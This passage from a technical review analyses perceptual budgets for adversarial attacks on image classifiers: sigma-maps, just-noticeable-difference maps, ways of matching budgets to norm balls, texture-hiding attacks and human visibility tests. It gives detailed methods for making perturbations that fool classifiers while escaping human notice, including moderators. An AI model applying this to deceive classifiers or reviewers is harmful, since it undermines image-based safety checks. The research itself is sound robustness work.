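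This rule depends on the direction of the edge. If the edge runs diagonally, so that the neighbours are 0.10 and 0.90 in both the row and the column, the limit rises from 0 to 0.46. Nothing in the masking data suggests so large a difference. Croce and Hein justify the rule by arguing that changes along axis-aligned edges are easy to spot. That is plausible for single pixels, since one odd pixel in a perfectly straight line makes a visible notch. But the rule also gives a limit of zero to regular horizontal or vertical stripes, such as window blinds, even though these can be a strong texture.

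Croce and Hein chose the square root partly to allow the attack larger changes. It enlarges small values, so it has a large effect in nearly flat areas. If two of the three values in a column are equal, the third differs by one level, and the row varies at least as much, the greyscale limit at κ = 0.8 is already about 9 levels. A little camera noise is enough to produce such differences, so in a photograph smooth areas and edges are much less protected than the zero in the example suggests.

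The limit can exceed the contrast of the texture that is supposed to hide the change. On a checkerboard of pixels alternating between 0.4 and 0.6, each pixel may move by about 0.25, which is enough to turn the pattern plain grey or to swap its light and dark squares. The sigma-map of a plain grey image is 0 everywhere, so the limit does not permit the reverse change. Norm balls are symmetric, since x is within ε of x′ whenever x′ is within ε of x. Croce and Hein prevent changes to the whole pattern by also capping the number of altered pixels, at 50 of 784 in one test on MNIST and 100 of 1,024 on CIFAR-10.

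Colour images follow a different rule. Let xᵢⱼ be the value of pixel i in colour channel j. The altered value is

x′ᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ) xᵢⱼ, with −κ ≤ λᵢ ≤ κ

All three channels of a pixel share the same λᵢ, so they rise or fall together. If σᵢⱼ is the same in all three, the change alters the pixel's brightness but not its hue or saturation. With κ = 0.4, the value for CIFAR-10, and σ = 0.20 in every channel, a pixel with red 0.60, green 0.40 and blue 0.20 can change by at most 8% of each value, or about 12, 8 and 4 levels.

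The attacker has one degree of freedom per pixel instead of three, so the possible colours of a pixel form a line segment instead of a box. After each gradient step, PGD must therefore project the pixel's new colour onto the line containing that segment and clip λᵢ to the allowed range. Because the change is proportional to xᵢⱼ, a channel with a value of 0 cannot change, however strong the texture around it. The rule also lowers the limit in nearly flat areas. For a mid-grey pixel, a one-level difference gives a limit of about 2 levels, compared with 9 on MNIST.

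### JND maps in the pixel domain

Image compression needed visibility thresholds long before adversarial attacks did. According to *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Face Recognition System* (2022), the pioneering per-pixel model combined the effects of brightness and contrast masking, and later models treated edges and textures separately. The resulting just noticeable difference (JND) maps give thresholds in grey levels, so in principle κ = 1 marks the limit of visibility.

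The brightness term depends on the average background level B around the pixel, on the scale from 0 to 255:

LA = 17 · (1 − √(B/127)) + 3 if B ≤ 127

LA = 3 · (B − 127)/128 + 3 if B > 127

The threshold on a flat patch is 20 levels for black, 3 for mid-grey and 6 for white. This version follows *GreedyFool*, except that Liu and colleagues use the brightest nearby pixel instead of the average. Wang and colleagues omit the final 3 from the first line. This is probably a mistake, because the threshold would then fall to 0 at mid-grey and jump straight back to 3.

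*Active Image Indexing* (2022), which describes a way to alter pictures slightly so that a search engine can find copies of them more easily, gives a typical contrast term:

CM = 0.115 · 16 · G^2.4 / (G² + 26²)

G is the local gradient, which measures how steeply brightness changes across the pixel's neighbours. The fraction has the same form and exponents as the response curve that Legge and Foley fitted in 1980. But in their model the threshold depends on the curve's slope, while the JND map uses the curve's height as the threshold, so the resemblance supports the map less than it might seem to.

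The two terms overlap, so the map adds them and subtracts part of the smaller one:

JND = LA + CM − 0.3 · min(LA, CM)

On a flat mid-grey patch, CM is 0 and the threshold is 3 levels. Where brightness rises by about 12 levels per pixel, a standard gradient filter gives G = 100. CM is then 10.9, and the threshold is 3 + 10.9 − 0.9, or about 13 levels. For colour images, *Active Image Indexing* multiplies the threshold by 0.24 for red, 0.12 for green and 0.63 for blue, and another factor sets the overall strength.

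A gradient filter of this kind compares the neighbours on either side of each pixel. In the finest textures, which alternate with every pixel, those two neighbours are equal, so the filter returns 0. It responds most strongly to edges, which mask relatively little. For their texture term, Wang and colleagues take the strongest response among four directional filters, each five pixels wide, and multiply it by a smoothed map of the image's edges.

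The constants also vary between programs. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) gives the contrast term without the factor of 0.115, which makes the term almost nine times as large relative to the brightness term unless another weight compensates. *Towards Top-Down Just Noticeable Difference Estimation of Natural Images* (2021) proposes a method that avoids such formulas. It estimates the most simplified copy of a picture that still looks identical to the original, then uses the difference between the two as the map.

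Attackers often depart from the thresholds in the maps. Wang and colleagues multiply theirs by 2.2 to 2.35 to get enough successful attacks. They argue from informal trials that occasionally exceeding the thresholds does little visible harm. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *AdvJND*, discard the absolute thresholds. They square the JND map, rescale it so that its highest value is ε, and divide everything below ε/2 by four. A pixel with half the maximum threshold therefore gets a limit of ε/16. The pixel with the highest threshold always gets the full ε, even in a picture of a blank wall, so this budget only ranks pixels by tolerance and no longer estimates what people can see.

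Another flaw is that the iterative version of this attack recomputes the map from the altered image at every step. Noise from earlier steps can be measured as texture, which raises the limits for later steps. A budget avoids this only if its map is computed once, from the clean image.

*SEGA* (2025), an attack on models that score image quality, uses a JND map as a filter instead. It computes the perturbation and then removes the parts that the map marks as inappropriate.

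### JND maps in the frequency domain

Pixel maps limit how much each pixel may change but not what pattern the changes form. Frequency-domain maps address this by limiting the patterns themselves. The usual tool is the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which is also the basis of JPEG compression. It describes each block of 8×8 pixels as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, from a uniform tone to the finest checks, and gives a coefficient for how much of each pattern the block contains. The budget then limits the change to each coefficient:

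|X′ᵤᵥ − Xᵤᵥ| ≤ κ · mᵤᵥ

X and X′ are the DCT coefficients of the clean and altered blocks. The allowed changes again form a box, but its sides run along the DCT patterns instead of the pixel values. The transform preserves lengths, so a perturbation has the same L2 norm whether measured in pixels or in coefficients, but its largest single change generally differs between the two.

*Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives the thresholds from a model of contrast sensitivity that includes the light levels of the display, the orientation of the pattern and the size of a pixel in degrees of visual angle. The spatial frequency of pattern (k₁, k₂) is

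f = (1/16) · √( k₁²/wₓ² + k₂²/w_y² )

where wₓ and w_y are the width and height of a pixel in degrees. At the viewing distance in Chandler and colleagues' experiments, with 36.8 pixels per degree, the coarsest stripes in a block have 2.3 cycles per degree and the finest checks have 22.8. Because pixel size enters the formula, the thresholds adjust to the viewing distance.

These thresholds are the same for every image because the attack uses one universal perturbation meant to work on many images. They describe which patterns are hard to see on a plain background and don't account for masking by texture. *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020) starts from similar thresholds but raises those for high frequencies above the visibility limit, because this made the attack stronger without making the perturbation much more visible.

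The frequency map of Wang and colleagues includes masking. It multiplies a factor for contrast sensitivity by a factor for the local contrast of the block, so the limits depend on both the pattern and the texture beneath it. However, their attack does not strictly enforce these limits. Each step multiplies the map by the raw gradient instead of its sign, and no projection follows, so a large gradient can push a coefficient past its limit.

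### How fast the tolerance grows

The maps differ in how much they increase an attacker's per-pixel budget as a texture gets stronger. The table shows how each budget changes when local variation increases sixteenfold, and includes Legge and Foley's power law and the later findings on photographs for comparison.

| Rule | Tolerance or threshold rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, proportional to SD | 16 |
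| Croce and Hein's greyscale sigma-map, square root | 4 |
| Contrast term of the JND map, gradient from 10 to 160 | 23 |
| Contrast term of the JND map, gradient from 60 to 960 | 3.6 |
| Legge and Foley's gratings, exponent 0.62 | 5.6 |
| Chandler and colleagues' textures, exponent 0.92 | 13 |
| Chandler and colleagues' edges, exponent 0.32 | 2.4 |
| Sebastian and colleagues' photographs, roughly proportional | 16 |

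The sigma-map comes closest to the grating data, and Luo and colleagues' rule comes closest to the results for textures in photographs. The JND term grows very quickly at small gradients and slowly at large ones, so it doesn't follow a single power law.

This comparison concerns only the shapes of the curves, because the standard deviation of three or nine neighbouring pixel values is not the contrast of a grating, and κ sets the height of each curve separately. If a viewer doubles a photograph's width and height and stands twice as far away, the eye receives the same picture, but neighbouring pixels differ by about half as much. Luo and colleagues' tolerance therefore drops by about half in smooth gradients and broad textures.

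The shape still affects where visible errors will occur. Suppose we choose κ so that Luo and colleagues' rule and the greyscale sigma-map agree on a strongly textured pixel. At a pixel with one sixteenth of the variation, Luo and colleagues' rule allows one sixteenth as much change, while the sigma-map allows a quarter as much. The sigma-map therefore allows four times as much change as the other rule in the smooth area, where people are most likely to notice it.

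### What the maps leave out

A pixel map does not account for the frequency and orientation of the perturbation. A limit of 3 levels per pixel allows both fine noise that alternates from pixel to pixel and broad stripes that raise and lower whole groups of pixels. Broad stripes are visible at much lower contrast than fine noise, so the JND map's 3-level floor is reasonable for the noise but far too high for the stripes.

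More detailed vision models compare the pattern with its background. In *It is hard to see a needle in a haystack* (2014), which describes software that stands in for a human observer, each frequency component masks the others according to how close they are in frequency and orientation. A component at twice the target's frequency has about a third of the full weight, and one tilted by more than 5 degrees has none. That cut-off is hard to reconcile with Foley and Boynton's finding that even strongly tilted gratings mask a target. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024), which predicts visible differences between images, calculates masking separately for each frequency band and colour channel, with weights for how much one channel masks another. Its fitted weights imply that light-dark contrast does not mask red-green contrast. If this is right, a busy black-and-white texture does little to hide a red-green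 perturbation, although most pixel maps would allow one there.

The pixel formulas also don't account for viewing distance. At 36.8 pixels per degree, a three-pixel window covers about 0.08 degrees. Watson and Solomon estimated that masking draws on an area 0.3 to 0.8 degrees wide, which is 11 to 29 pixels at this distance. A small smooth gap between leaves can therefore get a limit near zero even though the surrounding foliage would hide some change. The formulas also don't account for the display, because they use stored pixel values rather than the light that reaches the eye.

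Finally, a box does not limit the total change. A JND map estimates how far one pixel can change without being noticed, but the attacker can change every pixel to its limit at once. Changes that are invisible individually can be visible together, especially in smooth areas, where Legge and Foley's observers saw wide gratings more easily than narrow ones. Weighted L2 budgets and weighted sums like that of Luo and colleagues limit the total, but they allow larger changes at individual pixels.

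*Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) limits both the change at each pixel and the average change over the whole image. Each pixel has its own maximum, 12/255 on average, and the average change may not exceed 4/255, so an attacker can use the full limit at only about a third of the pixels. Shirian and Vadaei draw the per-pixel limits at random rather than from the image's texture, so their experiments do not test masking, but a masking map could set the limits instead.

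### How to match two budgets

To test whether a masking-based budget makes attacks more dangerous, researchers have to compare it with a norm ball of a suitable size. The norm ball's ε and the masking budget's κ have different units, so researchers have to match the two budgets on some other quantity. Their choice of quantity can by itself determine the result.

Suppose half of an image's values lie in smooth areas with m = 1 and half in texture with m = 4. The norm ball allows every value to change by up to 4 levels.

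| What is equal | Masking limit in smooth half | Masking limit in textured half | Relation to the norm ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value | 1 level | 4 levels | Lies entirely inside it |
| L2 size with every value at its limit | 1.4 levels | 5.5 levels | Neither contains the other |
| Largest change in the smooth half | 4 levels | 16 levels | Contains all of it |

All three rows use the same image and map. In the first row, every perturbation that the masking budget allows is also in the norm ball, so a perfect attacker cannot do better with the masking budget. In the last row, the masking budget allows every perturbation in the norm ball and more, so the attacker cannot do worse with it. In the middle row, the attacker could do better with either one.

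*AdvJND* shows how much this matters. Its rescaling makes the largest change equal to ε, as in the first row, and at equal ε its attack succeeds somewhat less often than the ordinary one, as expected. But Zhang, Qiao and colleagues also report that their images at ε = 0.2 looked about as good as the ordinary attack's at ε = 0.01. At those settings, their attack succeeds more often.

Two perturbations of equal L2 size can differ greatly in visibility, although matching budgets by L2 size is easy to calculate and treats them symmetrically. *Active Image Indexing* compares two perturbations of one picture. The first, with an L-infinity limit of 4 levels, had a root-mean-square size of about 3.9 levels. The second, shaped by a JND map, reached 23 levels at some pixels and had a root-mean-square size of about 4.9. The second was larger by both measures but much less noticeable, because the first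 left visible noise in the sea and sky. The second also scored higher on the structural similarity index, a computed measure of image quality, at 0.94 against 0.91. The researchers judged only this picture, and did so themselves, but the example shows why matching by L2 size can understate the case for masking.

Another method is to match the two attacks' success rates and then compare how the images look. Wang and colleagues adjusted the factor on their JND maps until the average success rate over six classifiers was about equal to that of an ordinary attack with a limit of 14 levels. Attacks with similar averages can still differ widely on individual classifiers. In one such pair, the ordinary attack succeeded on 64.2% of images against one undefended network and the frequency-based attack on 53.0%. Against one adversarially trained network, the rates were 32.1% and 49.2%. With a different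 set of classifiers, the two attacks would have needed different budgets to match, and the comparison of image quality would also have changed.

They also matched the attacks the other way round, lowering the ordinary attack's ε until a computed quality score was about equal and then comparing success rates. This is closer to the practical question of how much damage an attacker can do without being noticed. But the result depends on the score, and a formula that gives little weight to errors in texture will favour attacks that put their errors there, whether or not people would judge the images the same way.

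The most relevant way to match ε and κ is by how visible the perturbations are to people. Researchers would show observers images perturbed at several values of each, find the values at which observers detect both kinds of perturbation equally often, and run the attacks at those values. This takes many trials, and the result holds only for the screen, viewing distance and task in the experiment. For example, if observers can compare each image with the original, they will notice changes in texture that they would otherwise miss, and the matching value of κ will be lower.

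Even when two budgets are well matched, differences in attack strength can distort the comparison. Shirian and Vadaei gave all the attacks in their main comparison identical limits. By steering changes towards the pixels to which the classifier was most sensitive, they raised the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best of the matched attacks, without increasing the budget. An ordinary PGD attack merely adapted to a masking map may similarly fall short of what that budget allows, while norm-ball attacks have been refined for years.

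## Attacks that hide in textured regions

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss at pixel i. Small changes δᵢ raise the loss by about Σ gᵢδᵢ. If each pixel has its own limit κmᵢ, the attacker does best by moving every pixel to its limit in the direction of its gradient, which raises the loss by about κ Σ mᵢ|gᵢ|. If the number of altered pixels is also limited, the attacker does best by changing the pixels with the largest mᵢ|gᵢ|, which combine a strong effect on the classifier with surroundings that can hide a large change.

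This approximation holds only for small changes, because the gradient shifts as the image does. The attacks below deal with that in different ways.

### A greedy rule

Luo and colleagues rank pixels by |gᵢ| · SDᵢ, the size of the gradient times the local standard deviation (SD). This is roughly how much one unit of their budget raises the attack's objective. For example, a sky pixel with a gradient of 2 and an SD of 0.01 scores 0.02, while a gravel pixel with a gradient of 0.5 and an SD of 0.1 scores 0.05. The attack picks the gravel pixel, even though the classifier is four times as sensitive to the sky pixel.

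The attack takes small steps because the gradients change as it proceeds. If they never changed, the whole budget should go to the top pixel. Each step changes the 20 best pixels by 0.01 (about 2.5 levels) and recomputes the gradients, and the attack repeats this until it has used up the budget. If the SD is 0.1 throughout, each step uses 20 × 0.01/0.1 = 2, so a budget of 70 lasts for 35 steps. Searching for the best combination directly would take far too long, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose even 10 pixels out of 100.

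The targeted attack is designed to widen the gap between the probability of the target class and the highest probability of any other class, so that the network still assigns the altered image to the target class after compression or noise. Luo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small network that had 84.2% clean accuracy. After they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, 98.5% of their adversarial images still produced the target class, compared with 82.5% for an iterated sign attack at the same perceptual distance. At a standard deviation of 0.25, the figures were 62% and 21.5%.

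These percentages are survival rates among attacks that had already succeeded, and Luo and colleagues do not report how many did. The advantage may also have little to do with texture, because an older attack that pushes a few pixels to extreme values, wherever they lie, came second in every noise test.

### Testing pixels one at a time

Sigma-CornerSearch, the first of two attacks by Croce and Hein, needs no gradients. It uses only the classifier's output scores, one for each class:

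1. For every pixel, make two copies of the image, one with that pixel at the upper limit of the sigma-map and one with it at the lower limit. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so this gives 2,048 copies.
2. Run all the copies through the classifier. If one of them changes the answer, stop. Otherwise, rank the changes separately for each wrong class by how far they raise its score relative to that of the original class. One further ranking uses whichever wrong class scores highest.
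3. Keep the top N changes in each ranking and draw k of them at random, giving the change at rank i a probability of (2N − 2i + 1)/N² in each draw.
4. Apply the k changes together. If no combination works after a set number of attempts, increase k by one and try again.

With N = 100, the top-ranked change is 199 times as likely to be sampled as the last one. Step-by-step searches can get stuck after a poor early choice. Sampling avoids this, but it still assumes that changes that help individually also help together.

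The search can require many classifier queries. For the version without the sigma-map, Croce and Hein allowed 1,000 attempts per ranking and changes to up to 50 pixels. With ten classes, the attack can require testing 490,000 images to fool the classifier on a single picture. If an attacker had to send each image to a remote service, the number of requests would probably attract attention well before anyone inspected the pixels.

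### Projecting onto a few bounded pixels

Each step of sigma-PGD moves the image along the gradient and then projects the result onto the set of allowed images, which differ from the original in at most k pixels and stay within the sigma-map's limit at each of those pixels.

For a greyscale image, the projection first clips each pixel's proposed value yᵢ to its limits, giving zᵢ. It then computes

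φᵢ = (yᵢ − xᵢ)² − (yᵢ − zᵢ)²

φᵢ measures how much closer the result gets to the proposed image if pixel i keeps its clipped change instead of returning to its original value xᵢ. The projection keeps the changes to the k pixels with the largest φᵢ and resets all the others. Because each pixel's φᵢ is independent of the other pixels, this gives the exact nearest point in the allowed set.

Suppose only one pixel may change. The gradient step proposes a change of 0.30 at pixel A, whose limit is 0.05, and 0.20 at pixel B, whose limit is 0.16. For A, φ is 0.30² − 0.25² = 0.0275. For B, it is 0.20² − 0.04² = 0.0384. The projection keeps B because its φ is larger, so the limits influence which pixels the attack changes as well as how much it changes them.

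In colour images, each pixel can move only along a line, and the nearest point on that line is at

λᵢ = Σⱼ σᵢⱼxᵢⱼ(yᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ (σᵢⱼxᵢⱼ)²

where j runs over the three colour channels. The attack then clips λᵢ to the allowed range and selects pixels as before, with φᵢ summed over the channels.

At the same κ, sigma-PGD's changes are easier to see than sigma-CornerSearch's. Sigma-PGD always changes all k pixels, and it sometimes pushes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, which adds grain that a per-pixel limit cannot prevent. Croce and Hein made the changes less visible by lowering κ from 0.8 to 0.6 on MNIST and from 0.4 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10, but the attack then succeeded less often.

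### Sparsity or the sigma-map?

Croce and Hein report that their imperceptible attacks succeed 50–70% of the time against standard models, and they call it good news that this rate is lower than for the usual attacks. Their attacks limit both the number of pixels changed and the size of each change, and either limit could explain the lower rate.

They report accuracy under attack on 500 test images. The success rates below are the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. They are approximate because the clean accuracy was measured on the full test set, not just those 500 images. Both networks are small convolutional networks trained without adversarial examples.

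| Dataset | Attack | Limit on each pixel's change | Pixels allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | None | 15 of 784 | 96% |
| MNIST | CornerSearch | None | 15 of 784 | 91% |
| MNIST | Sigma-PGD | Sigma-map, κ = 0.8 | 50 of 784 | 50% |
| MNIST | Sigma-CornerSearch | Sigma-map, κ = 0.8 | 50 of 784 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | None | 10 of 1,024 | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | CornerSearch | None | 10 of 1,024 | 98% |
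| CIFAR-10 | Sigma-PGD | Sigma-map, κ = 0.4 | 100 of 1,024 | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sigma-CornerSearch | Sigma-map, κ = 0.4 | 100 of 1,024 | 41% |

Only sigma-PGD falls in the 50–70% range. Limiting the number of pixels an attacker can change does little by itself to prevent attacks, since changing ten unrestricted pixels fools the CIFAR-10 network on more than 90% of images. Adding the sigma-map lowers the success rate substantially, even though the attacker may change ten times as many pixels.

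However, the pixel limit matters more when each change must be small. The colour pixel with σ = 0.20 in the earlier example could change by 12, 8 and 4 levels in its three channels, or 24 in total, so a hundred such pixels could change by 2,400 levels. The usual L-infinity ball of 8/255 allows 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 levels, about ten times as much. Croce and Hein did not run the sigma-map without a pixel limit, so their results probably understate what an attacker could do by changing all the textured pixels at once.

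They also attacked a ResNet-50 network on larger photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes. Without the sigma-map, CornerSearch succeeded on 93% of 89 images and changed a median of 50 pixels out of 50,176. For the sigma-map version, they show example pictures but give no success rate.

### Attacks guided by JND maps

*AdvJND* drops the pixel limit and lets the attack alter the whole image, scaling the changes by a JND map. At ε = 0.2, or 51 levels, an iterated sign attack lowered the accuracy of an Inception-v3 network on ImageNet photographs from 97.8% to 1.3% without the map and to 2.4% with it. A single-step attack lowered accuracy to 43.6% without the map and 58.5% with it, so the map weakened this attack much more than the iterated one. On CIFAR-10, both iterated attacks lowered accuracy to 7.5%, which is below chance for ten classes. A budget of 51 levels is too large there to show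 any difference between them.

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues also report a 97.45% success rate for attacks on the photographs at ε = 0.08. They calculate this rate as one minus accuracy, so it includes the roughly 2% of images that the network misclassifies without any attack.

Their visual comparison, mentioned earlier, used ε = 0.2 for the attack with the map and ε = 0.01 for the attack without it. The attack with the map was less visible, even though its perturbation could be twenty times as large in L-infinity norm. They do not report L2 sizes.

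Wang and colleagues studied a harder setting, in which the attacker cannot see the target network. They computed each perturbation on one Inception-v3 network and then tested it on six other networks. Such transfer attacks need larger perturbations, which tend to be visible in smooth areas. The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three base attacks: a single gradient-sign step, an iterated attack with momentum, and one that also transforms the image at random between steps.

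With the ordinary limit of 14 levels, the three base attacks succeeded on 27.8%, 38.6% and 49.5% of images, averaged over the six networks. When Wang and colleagues instead matched the attacks by a computed quality score, the pixel-based JND map raised the success rates by 1.9, 3.0 and 4.5 percentage points, and the frequency-based map raised them by 10.1, 11.5 and 13.1 points.

When average success rates were about equal, the attack with the frequency map did worse than the ordinary attack on all three conventionally trained networks and better on all three adversarially trained ones, whichever base attack was used. Part of the map's advantage may therefore come from using patterns that these adversarially trained networks handle badly, rather than from hiding the changes better.

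The pixel map also puts some of the perturbation into shadows rather than texture. By the formula that Wang and colleagues print, a flat black area has a threshold of 17 levels. Their largest factor, 2.35, raises this to 40, nearly three times the ordinary limit. They don't report the L2 or L-infinity size of the finished perturbations, so their results cannot show how much larger a perturbation the better appearance requires under either norm.

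Attacks on speech recognisers use auditory masking in the same way, putting the perturbation at times and frequencies where louder sounds in the recording cover it.

### Making the perturbation as smooth as the picture

*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) restricts the pattern of the changes rather than their size. The method links each pixel to its neighbours, strongly where the colours are similar and weakly where they differ, then averages the perturbation along the links. In a clear sky all the links are strong, so the whole area can become slightly lighter or darker but cannot acquire grain. On gravel the links are weak, so neighbouring pixels can change independently.

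If z is the unrestricted perturbation, the smoothed one, r, minimises

(α/2) Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ‖² + (1 − α) ‖r − z‖²

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between pixels i and j, and r̂ᵢ is rᵢ divided by the square root of pixel i's total link strength. The first term penalises differences between linked pixels and the second keeps r close to z. The setting for photographs was α = 0.997, which puts nearly all the weight on smoothness. A final rescaling keeps the smoothing from shrinking the perturbation.

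They added the smoothing to two attacks. For PGD with an L2 budget, they smooth the gradient at each step. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's squared L2 size and a classification loss, they optimise z itself and account for the smoothing when they compute its gradient. The table gives the success rate, followed by the mean L2 size of the successful perturbations.

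| Attack | MNIST, small network | ImageNet, InceptionV3 | ImageNet, ResNetV2-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100%, 1.71 | 100%, 1.80 | 100%, 3.63 |
| Smoothed PGD | 97%, 3.36 | 96%, 2.10 | 93%, 4.80 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100%, 2.49 | 99%, 4.91 | 99%, 9.84 |
| Smoothed Carlini–Wagner | 100%, 1.97 | 99%, 3.00 | 98%, 5.99 |

Smoothing made the PGD perturbations larger, by 17% on InceptionV3 and by almost a factor of two on MNIST. It made the Carlini–Wagner perturbations smaller, which Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues call surprising. An extra restriction cannot reduce the size of the smallest perturbation that works, so the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack must have found perturbations well above the minimum size. The plain PGD results confirm this, since its perturbations were smaller than those of ordinary Carlini–Wagner on all three networks and less than half the size on the two ImageNet networks.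 On every network, both smoothed attacks produced perturbations with larger L2 norms than the best unrestricted attack in the table.

To check visibility, they built a filter that exaggerates small local differences in a single image. In their example, it exposed the noise from several standard attacks but not the smoothed perturbation. They do not report L-infinity sizes.

### Why texture is enough

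Restricting an attack to part of the picture requires larger changes there. If the classifier is about equally sensitive everywhere and the attacker can change only a share p of the pixel values, each of those values has to change 1/p times as much to raise the loss by the same amount. The L-infinity size of the attack then grows by a factor of 1/p and the L2 size by 1/√p, while the L1 size, the sum of the absolute changes, stays the same.

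For InceptionV3, whose usual input is 299×299 pixels, the mean L2 size of 1.80 under PGD is about 0.9 levels per value if spread evenly. An attacker restricted to the most textured quarter of the picture would need changes of about 3.5 levels there, for an L2 size of 3.6. The JND map allowed about 13 levels on a strong texture, which leaves the attacker plenty of room because such small changes can fool ordinary networks.

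Against a model that withstands 4 levels at every pixel, the same calculation gives more than 16 levels in the textured quarter, which is above the map's estimate of what stays hidden. The advantage of hiding in texture may therefore shrink as models become more robust. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* offers some support for this. On an adversarially trained InceptionV3 network, PGD still succeeded on every image, but smoothed PGD succeeded on only 69%, with a mean L2 size of 7.86 instead of 3.89.

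Classifiers may also be more sensitive to changes in textured areas than elsewhere. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch et al., 2018) compared how people and networks classified images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another. People tended to classify a cat with an elephant's skin as a cat, while the networks tended to classify it as an elephant. If a network relies on fine surface patterns to identify objects, changes to those patterns should affect its output more than equally large changes elsewhere. In the formula at the start of this section, |gᵢ| would then be large where mᵢ is large.

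This explanation is plausible, but the attacks described here do not test it, because they change both where the perturbation goes and how large it may be. A direct test would compare the success rates of attacks on equal numbers of textured and smooth pixels, with equal limits on the perturbation. The sparse attacks also show that a network can fail even when the attack does not favor textured regions. Croce and Hein found that CornerSearch without the sigma-map changed, on average, 0.21% of the input values to their CIFAR-10 network but 19.45% of the values in its last hidden layer.

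Limiting changes in smooth regions hinders an attacker most when the picture has little texture. *AdvJND* shows this on FashionMNIST, a set of simple greyscale pictures of clothes on plain backgrounds. The iterated attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 5.7% without the map and 16.6% with it, a much larger gap than on photographs. In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, one of the worst cases for the attacker is a photograph that is flat along its stripes. Smoothed PGD needed a perturbation with an L2 norm of 31.76 to attack it, compared with 2.77 for ordinary PGD.

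### Recent work on allocation

The attack in *Don't Waste the Noise* favours the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive, and it measures that sensitivity only once, from the gradient on the clean image. It uses only the factor |gᵢ| from the product mᵢ|gᵢ| and does not consider texture, whereas Luo and colleagues use both factors.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) examine how well an attack can move its perturbation to other pixels when it loses the ones it would otherwise change. They fixed the L1 size and gradually tightened a limit on the change to each value, using three attacks on six combinations of dataset and conventionally trained network. In all 18 cases, a limit of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate.

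The ImageNet budget is an L1 size of 20, or 5,100 levels. With a limit of 4 levels per value, an attacker can use it up by changing 1,275 of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 image, less than 1%. One attack fooled ResNet-50 on 85% of images under this limit, compared with 89% without it. Against ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the same attack's success rate rose from 63.5% to 67.3% under the limit. A tighter limit only removes options, so it can't make the budget more dangerous, and the rise must come from a better search.

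These experiments set the same limit on how much each pixel value can change and let the attacker choose which pixels to alter. They show that there are many successful perturbations, but not that enough of these lie in textured regions.

Shirian and colleagues also show that an attack has to apply its limits while it searches. When they ran an attack on CIFAR-10 without a per-value limit and then clipped the finished perturbation to 16/255, it succeeded on 3.8% of images. The same attack succeeded on 91.9% when it applied the limit at every step. An experimenter who computes an ordinary perturbation and then trims it with a masking map could therefore badly underestimate how often attacks can succeed within a masking-based budget.

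Results varied more for adversarially trained models. Against XCiT, a transformer trained to resist L-infinity attacks, the strongest attack lost more than 5% of its success under every limit tested, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. That training covers small changes at every pixel, so large changes at a few pixels may still work. A masking-based budget allows such changes only where the picture has texture to hide them.

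## What people can see under each budget

Masking maps predict which changes people will miss, but only tests with human observers can show whether those predictions hold for adversarial images. The published tests differ in the questions people answer and the kinds of pictures they see, and two tests with the same ε can give very different results.

### Three kinds of test

In a side-by-side comparison, people see the original and the altered image together and say which one is altered. This is the most sensitive test because the original shows what the texture should look like. It also suits research on image protection, where the owner has both versions and wants them to look the same.

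In a single-image test, people see one picture without its original and say whether someone has altered it. They have to rely on their idea of what an untouched photograph looks like, and may mistake camera noise or compression artifacts for an attack. A moderator checking an uploaded photograph is in this position.

In a label test, people say what the picture shows. This checks whether the image's true label is unchanged, as an adversarial example requires. It does not measure whether the change is invisible, since people can still recognize a dog under obvious grain.

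The choice of test can also favour one budget over another. Seeing the original helps people find changes in texture, but grain in a clear sky looks wrong even without the original. A masking-based budget should therefore compare better with a norm ball in single-image tests than in side-by-side ones.

### Hit rates, false alarms and d-prime

The hit rate, H, is the share of altered images that people call altered. A high hit rate alone doesn't show that people can see the changes, because someone who calls every image altered has a hit rate of 100%. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of clean images that people call altered, so measuring it requires clean images in the test.

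Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, d-prime:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The theory assumes that each image gives the viewer an impression of how altered it looks. These impressions follow a bell curve for clean images and a curve with the same shape but a higher mean for altered ones. The viewer answers "altered" when the impression exceeds a cutoff. d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and it is 0 if the viewer cannot tell altered images from clean ones.

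If one viewer flags 84% of altered images and 50% of clean ones, and another flags 50% and 16%, both have a d′ of about 1. They distinguish altered images from clean ones equally well, but the second is more cautious about flagging an image.

When people choose which of two images is altered and don't favor either position, d′ = √2 · z(P), where P is the proportion of correct answers. The 79% threshold common in grating experiments corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. Sebastian and colleagues used a criterion of 69% correct on single patches, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 for an unbiased observer. A d′ near 1 is therefore a reasonable dividing line between changes people mostly miss and changes they mostly see.

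### Early evidence against norms

Researchers knew early on that norms might not measure visibility well. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) notes that the usual norms need not match how large a perturbation looks, which depends on both the number of pixels changed and the largest change. But it calls the matter a technical point "of little importance in practice".

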